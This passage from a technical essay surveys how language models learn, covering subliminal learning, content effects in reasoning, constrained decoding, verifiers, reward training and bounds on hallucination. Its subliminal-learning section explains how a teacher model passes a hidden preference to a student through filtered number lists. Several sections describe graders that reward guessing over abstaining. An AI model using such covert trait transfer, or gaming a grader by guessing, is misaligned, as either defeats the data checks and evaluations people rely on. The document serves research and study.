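| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For a two-by-two table, the nuclear norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

This is 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore sets x to 1, which means the model infers that Raul programs in Java. If training instead minimised the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x², it would set x to 0, and the model would infer nothing about Raul. The team's one-layer network did fail to make the inference when they merged the two matrices into one.

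This calculation does not depend on whether living in France affects a person's choice of programming language. Still, the guess about Raul is reasonable given the fine-tuning data, in which every resident of France whose programming language appears uses Java. A person who knew nothing else would guess the same. It is a mistake only because we know that countries have little to do with programming languages. Living in Paris doesn't logically imply speaking French either, and that inference is better only because it is more often true.

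### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it may add 654, 823, 571 and so on. A filter discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trains on the remaining lists. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

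The strength of the effect depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction restricted to a few directions. The rank is the number of directions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student model with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights could all change.

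Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA and was strongest at middling ranks. Feng and colleagues attribute this peak to the choice of learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Penalising large changes to the weights and using more lists both strengthened it. They suggest that low ranks, these penalties and more lists all favour simple solutions, which in this case express the teacher's preference more strongly.

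Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, identified what passes from teacher to student. They measured how the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity:

v(teacher) = mean activity (with the instruction) − mean activity (with a neutral instruction)

They then measured how training on the lists shifts the student's activity, and found that this shift points in nearly the same direction as v(teacher). When they removed v(teacher) from the teacher's activity while it wrote the lists, students trained on those lists hardly acquired the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

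On this account, the shift that makes a model more likely to write "cat" also makes certain numbers slightly more likely, because of accidental features of that model's weights. The student is trained to predict those numbers. Shifting its activity in the same direction improves its predictions, and the same shift makes it prefer cats. This explains why transfer mostly fails between different models, whose weights have different accidental features. It also fits the team's finding that for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding v(teacher) directly could not make the animal the model's favourite, and the preference didn't pass to students either.

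Zur and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that the softmax bottleneck entangles tokens, so that raising the logit of "owl" also raises the logits of some unrelated number tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) summarises both proposals. Blank and colleagues note that the effect persists when training excludes the entangled tokens, which counts against Zur and colleagues' proposal as a full explanation.

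Subliminal learning is fragile. Morgulis and Hewitt found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when they used an instruction to give the teacher its preference, although adding a vector to the teacher's activity worked much better. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, and included Qwen's standard opening instruction during training. The fine-tuned model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when the test included that instruction and in 13% when it didn't, compared with 9% before training.

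Saying that one's favourite animal is the cat breaks no rule of logic or meaning, but a person who read the lists of numbers would find nothing about cats in them. The link between the numbers and the animal exists only inside the network, so the meaning of a model's training data is an incomplete guide to what the model will learn from it.

### The same rules, a different sample

Problems in formal logic are a cleaner test, because solving them should not depend on association. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on fixed-form true-or-false questions. A simple example is "Alice is smart. If smart, then evil. Is Alice evil?" The hardest problems required six steps. The adjectives were arbitrary labels, so knowledge of the world did not help. The team also wrote out a set of weights that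 solved every problem in the class, which proved that the architecture was capable of the task.

They generated training problems in two ways. In one, they chose the facts and rules at random and then worked out which conclusions followed. In the other, they first decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every problem in the class, so the two collections differ only in how likely each problem is to appear.

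A model trained on the first collection solved 95.5% of new six-step problems from that collection but 57.3% of those from the second, where random guessing would score 50%. A model trained on the second collection solved 99.0% of six-step problems from the second and 69.2% of those from the first. A model trained on both solved 55.2% of six-step problems from a third collection, which contained more alternative proofs.

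Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call statistical features, such as the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can never invalidate a proof, so a given statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the first collection, most statements were provable once a problem had more than 40 rules, so a model could guess better than chance by counting rules, without any reasoning. Balancing the data for one such feature leaves countless others. The shortcut is a consequence of logic, but it is a poor substitute for following the rules because its reliability depends on how the problems are generated.

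### Believable conclusions

Ordinary language makes such shortcuts more tempting, because a conclusion can seem true or false regardless of the argument for it. Psychologists call the resulting errors content effects. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion: "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors." The argument is invalid, because the professors who read need not include any students. People usually notice this, but they are much more likely to accept the argument if "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", even though the form is the same.

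Lampinen and colleagues gave new syllogisms to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both did better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. On an easier task, completing statements such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", believability had no significant effect on the accuracy of either people or models.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured the effect on 1,280 syllogisms about animals and other familiar categories. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on a held-out part of the set, when it answered directly and when it first reasoned step by step. The valid examples are valid on the assumption that labradors and canines exist.

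| Argument | Example | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.0% | 100% |

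A believable conclusion raised direct accuracy on valid arguments by 39 points, and an unbelievable conclusion raised it on invalid arguments by 31 points. The content effect is the average of the two, 35 points.

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues used the same subtraction that other researchers had used to find directions for truth. They computed one direction that separates arguments the model classifies as valid from those it classifies as invalid, and another that does the same for statements it classifies as true or false. The cosine similarity of these two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The validity direction was nearly at right angles to directions for unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless requests. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity could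 change its answer from "invalid" to "valid". The content effect was larger in models where the two directions were more alike.

The network therefore represents validity, but this representation overlaps with its representation of truth. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites similar findings by Kim and colleagues, who located reasoning mechanisms that work independently of content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. The overlap resembles the one in the taxi model, which had a good map but produced illegal turns because it mixed up two intersections.

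### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Step-by-step reasoning cut the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 35 points to under 10. In Qwen3-14B, which was trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 21 points to less than 2.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why reasoning helps. The researchers gave models chains of comparisons that sometimes reversed the familiar order, such as "trucks are larger than windmills", and asked about two items that the chain didn't compare directly. A model can answer from memory, using an internal direction that orders objects by size, or it can work through the comparisons in the prompt. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, direct answers were more accurate when the prompt agreed with the familiar order than when it reversed it. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on reversed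 orders improved when the model had more tokens for reasoning.

The team then disabled each route separately in Qwen3-32B. Erasing the internal direction damaged answers from memory but left reasoned answers intact. Switching off 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, damaged reasoned answers but had little effect on answers from memory. The two routes are therefore largely independent, and longer reasoning gives the prompt more influence over the result.

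Longer reasoning doesn't completely solve the problem, however. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to reason step by step often wrote a justification for the believable answer. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) found that asking for reasoning helped only a little, whereas reinforcement learning made models judge syllogisms more consistently. Some systematic errors remained, such as with categories that have no members.

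Results also vary widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared 14 models on problems where logic and believability agreed and on problems where they conflicted. Twelve did better when the two agreed. The gap was less than 2 points for the best models but reached 46.9 points among the weaker ones. *DERELAB* (2026) tested a related fault, confirmation bias, in problems where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type, including one where GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94. On the same problem type, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking had a gap of only 0.008.

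*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) is the closest recent parallel to the BERT experiment. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on artificial problems that took two reasoning steps. Both models solved new two-step problems perfectly but failed almost completely when the number of steps changed. Writing out the steps therefore doesn't ensure that a model has learned a general procedure. But these models were fairly small and narrowly fine-tuned, so the result is weak evidence about leading models, which learn from many kinds of problems of very different lengths.

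### The same errors in people

A common reply to this evidence is that people make the same mistakes. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Russin and colleagues gave 99 people a list of statements about which animals were heavier. Those whose list contradicted the real order made more mistakes than those whose list followed it. People make more of these errors under time pressure, much as models do when they answer without reasoning, but people also make them when they take their time and reason aloud.

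Lampinen and colleagues also found that models tended to get the same individual syllogisms wrong as people did, and were less confident on those that people answered more slowly. They suggest that models may reproduce errors from human writing, or that believability may be a useful guide for both people and models, since most of the conclusions they encounter are believable whatever the quality of the argument.

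People also show content effects, so these errors do not prove that a system cannot reason, which is the strongest conclusion critics draw from them. The comparison with people applies less well to subliminal learning, which depends on teacher and student models starting with nearly identical weights, a condition that no two people meet. Content effects can still do harm, since a human reviewer with the same bias is likely to miss the mistakes that a model makes because the conclusion sounds right.

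The opposite error, rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion sounds wrong, matters more for new ideas. Saccheri made a version of this mistake when he rejected the theorems of his own new geometry. Qwen2.5-32B rejected 39% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions when it answered directly, but only 7% when it reasoned step by step first.

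## Rules added from outside the model

If training has not made a model follow a rule reliably, developers can enforce the rule with other software that blocks every token that would break it, or that checks finished outputs and discards those that fail. They can also train the model further, rewarding it for outputs that pass the check. Only the further training changes the model's weights, and therefore its probabilities.

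### Blocking tokens

People often need output in a fixed format that another program can read, such as a list of fields or a piece of code. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid in that format. In constrained decoding, a parser follows the text as the model writes it and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, a step called masking, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. Unlike truncation sampling, which removes tokens with low scores, masking removes tokens that break a rule, so the grammar becomes a hard constraint on the output.

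*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) presents a method that works out in advance what each token in the vocabulary requires of the parser. With this preparation, a model writes almost as fast with masking as it would without a grammar.

But masking can distort the relative odds of the valid strings. Suppose a toy model has to name a large American city, and the grammar accepts only one-word names. The model starts with "New" 60% of the time and "Chicago" 40% of the time. After "New", it gives "York" a probability of 99% and "ark" 1%. The parser has to allow "New" because "Newark" is a valid answer. It then blocks "York", so every answer that starts with "New" becomes "Newark".

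| Answer | Model alone | With masking | Model's own odds among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Newark | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Chicago | 40% | 40% | 98.5% |

The model alone was about 67 times as likely to answer "Chicago" as "Newark". With masking, "Newark" is the more likely answer.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the same effect with a real model, Mixtral. When prompted for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time. The researchers then used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under this grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because once the model had started with 0, it could only write 00000.

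Their remedy is to aim for the last column of the table, in which the valid strings keep the odds the model gave them. This requires weighting each token by the probability c that the model, if it continued freely after that token, would produce a valid string:

new P(token) = P(token) × c(token) / (sum of P × c over all tokens)

In the toy example, c is 0.01 for "New" and 1 for "Chicago". The weighted values are 0.006 and 0.4, which scale up to 1.5% and 98.5%. Masking amounts to rounding every c above zero up to 1.

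Nobody can calculate c exactly for long texts, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the same values as masking and corrects them after each sample. Once it has drawn "Newark", it has recorded that 99% of the probability after "New" belonged to a blocked token, so it lowers c from 1 to 0.01. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but this can take a long time. In one programming task, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. In another, where its estimates converged slowly, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) argues that ASAp is impractical because it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

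Rejection sampling, which draws complete strings from the model until one is valid, gives exactly the right odds without estimating c. It would need about 2.5 attempts on average in the toy example, but far too many if the model rarely produces the required format. After an error, masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes a compromise that goes back a random distance, most often to a recent point where the model was uncertain.

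### Why there is no grammar of truth

In the first programming task, masking produced 2,000 programs that all obeyed the grammar, but only 12 did what the task required. Correct form is much easier to enforce than correct content, because masking depends on knowing at every step whether the text so far can still become a valid string. A parser can check this for a grammar by tracking things such as open brackets.

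A mask that enforced a ban on contradictions would have almost nothing to block, because nearly any unfinished text can still become valid. "The shop is open and the shop is not" could continue with "busy", and even a completed contradiction may turn out to be a quotation. A formal language without quotations or ambiguity would remove this problem, but not the difficulty of checking consistency. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved a result that implies no program can decide, for every set of statements in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether they are consistent.

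Truth also depends on facts about the world. A developer could write a grammar that accepts "Paris is the capital of France" and rejects "Paris is the capital of Italy", but only by including a list of capitals. This works when somebody has already written down the true answers, but no such list exists for a new idea.

### Checking finished proofs

Checking a complete proof is much easier than deciding whether a statement has one. In Lean, a computer language for mathematics, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program at the core of Lean then checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The result does not depend on the probability the language model gave the proof, so Lean rejects an invalid proof even if that probability was 99%.

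Logic is therefore a hard constraint on the proofs that Lean accepts, but the model can still write invalid ones. If only accepted proofs reach the user, the combined system obeys the rules even in the strict sense used in the argument from softmax, because the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

Lean can also enforce semantic rules if somebody writes the definitions. If the code defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, Lean will reject any supposed proof that a bachelor is married. It can't check whether the definition matches what English speakers mean by the word, so a person has to confirm that the formal theorem expresses the intended idea. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. A checker for Frege's system would have accepted a proof of Russell's contradiction, because the contradiction follows from Frege's axioms.

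The cost of this method depends on how often the model succeeds. At one cent per sample, finding a proof costs about $10 if the model gets it right once in a thousand samples, and about $10 million if it gets it right once in a billion. A checker can't produce a valid proof that the model never samples.

Checking parts of a proof separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Getting the whole proof right in one go would take about 10 billion attempts. If a checker could confirm each correct step before the model moved on, each step would take about ten attempts, and the whole proof about 100. The reduction is smaller in practice, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem.

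Most verifiers are less reliable than Lean. A program may pass all its tests and still contain an error, and an answer key can't detect bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. If a fraction s of the model's outputs are correct and a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of the incorrect ones, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

If a model produces a correct output with probability s = 10^-6 and the verifier accepts an incorrect one with probability f = 10^-4, only about 1% of accepted outputs are correct. Searching for very improbable ideas therefore requires a verifier that accepts incorrect outputs less often than the model produces correct ones.

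### Rewarding correct samples

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks during training, so that later samples pass more often. In a common version, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

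Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the problems a model could learn most from therefore give it no reward signal. If the chance of a correct answer is one in a thousand, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

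A solution that the model never samples receives no direct training signal, but its probability can still rise because the same weights produce the answers to all problems. A technique that earned rewards on easier problems may also become more likely on harder ones.

Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of this training, which makes every correct answer m times as likely relative to every incorrect one. If the correct answers to a problem had a total probability of c before training, their total afterwards is

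m × c / (1 − c + m × c)

With m = 9, a success rate of 10% rises to 50%, but a success rate of 10^-12 rises only to about 9 × 10^-12. As m grows without limit, the probability of incorrect answers falls to zero and the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another. Sampling from the original model and discarding every answer that a perfect checker rejects would give the same distribution. The idealised training adds no answer to the model's support and never makes a problem harder to solve. If real training makes some problems harder, the cause must be something the idealisation leaves out, such as the small number of samples or the weights that different problems share.

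Training can only teach the rule that the verifier applies. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B on factual questions. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered and the version trained with rewards left only 63, although their accuracy on questions that both attempted was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.1%). Rewards may not be the main cause of the drop in unanswered questions, since a version trained on worked examples left only 76.

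### Solutions lost and gained

To find out whether such training gives a model new abilities, researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a high pass@1 is reliable. Pass@256 also counts problems that the model rarely solves, as long as at least one of 256 attempts is correct.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the two measures can move in opposite directions. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems kept out of its training.

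| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern also held for other models and for programming and visual problems. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the reward-trained model solved one problem that the base model couldn't, but failed on four that the base model could solve.

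Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because random code hardly ever passes a set of tests.

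They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what a reward-trained model can solve. Part of their evidence is that the base model gives high probability to the solutions the trained model writes, but they tested this on only two problems. The results on solved and unsolved problems are stronger evidence.

Wu and colleagues compared the models question by question and allowed many more attempts. Most of their tests allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question, though the OLMo test allowed only 256. A question is "lost" if only the original model solved it, and "gained" if only the reward-trained model did.

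| Reward-trained model | Solved by both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model they tested. Some turnover is inevitable, because a model that solves a question only once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and miss it in the next. If training changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could easily explain the Phi-4 model's 23 losses and 16 gains, but not ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains.

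These totals make discovery look rarer than it was, because the starting models had already solved most of the questions. ProRL failed on 6.8% of the questions its starting model could solve and solved 5.7% of those its starting model could not.

One possible cause of the losses is that reward training removes words that begin a new line of thought. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO gradually suppresses improbable uses of "wait", "however" and "perhaps". Rewarding randomness in general made matters worse, because it also promoted irrelevant words such as "cost". Protecting only improbable tokens that still had at least 2% of the top token's probability raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests to 60.17%, 2.66 points above earlier methods. The team did not count lost solutions,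 so the connection with Wu and colleagues' results is plausible but unproven.

### Solutions the base model did not show

The strongest opposing claims come from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues used rewards to train models for an unusually long time. According to Tu and colleagues, the project reported solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model was weakest. Tu and colleagues also describe work by Andre He and colleagues, who gave extra reward to improbable correct proofs and found that their model could then prove more theorems when given many attempts.

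Wu and colleagues' tests of a ProRL model show how much such claims depend on the number of attempts. One task is to colour a network of points so that no two connected points share a colour.

| Attempts | Original model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 256 | 28.7% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

The results after 4,096 attempts show that the original model could already solve most of these problems, though very few of its attempts succeeded. A researcher who stopped at eight attempts might have concluded that training had created the ability to solve them. ProRL keeps a larger lead in a planning task called Boxnet, where it solved 49.2% of problems within 16,384 attempts, compared with 34.5% for the original model.

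Some of the apparent gains in such tests may come from answer format. The original model often wrote correct answers in a form that the verifier rejected, such as the wrong notation for a fraction. ProRL had been trained on the same kinds of tasks and mostly used the expected form. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and made the verifier more lenient, so their results differ from those reported for ProRL. They suggest that the remaining gains may come from combining partial skills more reliably, or from format differences that their corrections missed.

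Pass@k therefore measures what a model produces within a sampling budget and not what is in its support, which includes every correct solution both before and after training. Even if a model fails n times in a row, its chance of success could be anything up to a limit that shrinks as n grows. With 95% confidence, that limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 8,192 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. The test can't distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from one of 10^-40, though more computing power could overcome only the first.

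A model trained on solutions from elsewhere doesn't have to sample them itself first. The pretraining loss applies to whatever text the developers supply, so it can raise the probability of steps the model would practically never have tried. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues compared reward training with training on written solutions, using the same starting model and problem set for both. On one mathematics test, reward training did better with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but training on written solutions did better with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

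Cai and colleagues combined the two methods in 2026. In each of three rounds, they sampled from a model to find problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. They did this with five models and tested each on 560 other problems. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before. Ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, whereas the combined method raised it by 9.8.

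The models had not seen the teacher's solutions to the test problems, so they must have learned something that carried over to new ones, though it is less clear that this was a new way of reasoning. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt here, although its developer had reported a score of 86%. The test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, seem to have held it back, and some of the gains may come from adapting to those conditions. A problem also counted as unsolved after 256 failed attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. If the team had drawn several thousand samples, the starting models would probably have produced some of the 226 solutions without any training.

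## Unseen statements as errors and discoveries

A model that only repeated statements from an accurate training text would make no factual errors, but it could never state anything new. To produce a truth missing from the text, a model must give some probability to unseen statements, many of which are false. A plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Softmax gives every unseen statement some probability, but it doesn't determine their total probability or how much of that total goes to true statements.

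### Counting facts that appear once

Suppose a training set consists of 1,000 documents, each stating one fact and each drawn at random from the same large source. In 150 of them, the fact appears in no other document in the set. The missing mass is the probability that the next document drawn will state a fact absent from the training set. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is 150/1,000, or 15%.

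To see why this works, take out one of the 1,000 documents at random and pretend it is the next one to arrive. The chance that its fact appears nowhere in the other 999 is exactly 15%. One document more or less hardly matters, so the figure should be about right for document 1,001 too. In symbols, if fact i has probability p(i) and there are n documents, the two expected values are

missing mass = sum over i of p(i) × (1 − p(i))^n

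share of documents with a fact seen once = sum over i of p(i) × (1 − p(i))^(n − 1)

Each pair of terms differs only by a factor of 1 − p(i), which is close to one for rare facts. The estimate doesn't require knowing what the facts are about or how many exist. The missing 15% could be spread across a few hundred facts or a billion.

### A lower bound on falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this estimate to prove that some models must produce falsehoods even if everything they read was true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. It makes four assumptions:

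1. Each document states at most one such fact.
2. The training documents contain no falsehoods.
3. Possible falsehoods of the same kind vastly outnumber the truths.
4. Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to state each of them equally often.

The bound also depends on calibration. Take all the statements to which a model gives some particular probability. If the model is calibrated, their average probability in the source is the same. Miscalibration is the share of the probability that would have to move to make this true of every such group. With 99% confidence,

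hallucination rate ≥ monofact share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where the monofact share is the share of documents whose fact appears only once. With 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, so a monofact share of 15% guarantees nothing. With a million documents and the same share, the last term is 0.007. If falsehoods are numerous enough to make the third term negligible, at least 14% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements are then false.

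The source puts about 15% of its probability on unseen facts, so a calibrated model must put roughly as much on unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model has no way to identify the true ones. A model that only repeated random training documents would never produce a falsehood, but the bound implies that its miscalibration would be at least 14%. Pretraining discourages this solution because it penalises a model for giving no probability to facts that the source later produces.

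The bound does not apply to what Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523. These follow rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong. The bound also does not explain why chatbots invent references to scientific papers. Most real papers appear in many bibliographies and indexes, so few are monofacts. Something else must be the cause, perhaps the limit on how much a model can store.

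Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the monofact share, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucinations by up to 40%.

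### Innovation without calibration

A natural response is to give up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this helps only if the model also stops saying new things. They keep the assumptions that truths are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most K truths and U unseen statements, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ (probability on unseen statements) × (1 − K/(δ × U))

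For example, with a million truths, 10^12 unseen statements and δ at 1%, at least 99.99% of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements falls on falsehoods. This holds for any model, calibrated or not, and more training data doesn't help.

The conclusion is bleak because the framework counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct theorem that Wikipedia would never print is therefore a hallucination. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but not for chemistry, where a formula whose electric charges balance is more likely to be correct than a random one. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on what outputs mean could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

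### Why models guess

Refusing to answer is another way to avoid falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the earlier theory to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". They turn a model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. They prove that

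error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / possible errors) − miscalibration

where miscalibration now means a mismatch at that one threshold. A model that can't recognise valid statements will therefore also generate invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't recognise the right date for someone whose birthday it never read. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of them wrong.

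"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable for language models in general. A program that answered what it could with a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The paper attributes chatbots' continued guessing to grading. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviewed gave "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, just as a verifier can in reward training.

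Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and an answer that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average.

This threshold is sensible for birthdays, but applying it to research would exclude most of a model's conjectures. A new material with a 20% chance of being stable may be well worth testing. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could detect it.

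### A frontier of plausible candidates

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to discovery, defined as producing a true statement absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for such statements. The new theory therefore divides unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast remainder to which the old assumptions still apply. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true.

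Let γ be the average probability of being true among the candidates that a model proposes, weighted by how often it proposes them. A fraction γ of its frontier statements should then be discoveries and the rest errors:

discoveries per error = γ / (1 − γ)

Since γ lies between α and β, this exchange rate lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.01 and β is 0.2, then on the frontier a model makes between one discovery per 99 errors and one per 4 errors. Where a model falls in this range depends on how well it picks candidates.

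The monofact share limits how much probability a calibrated model can put on the frontier, which leads to an upper bound on discovery:

expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (monofact share + miscalibration + sampling error)

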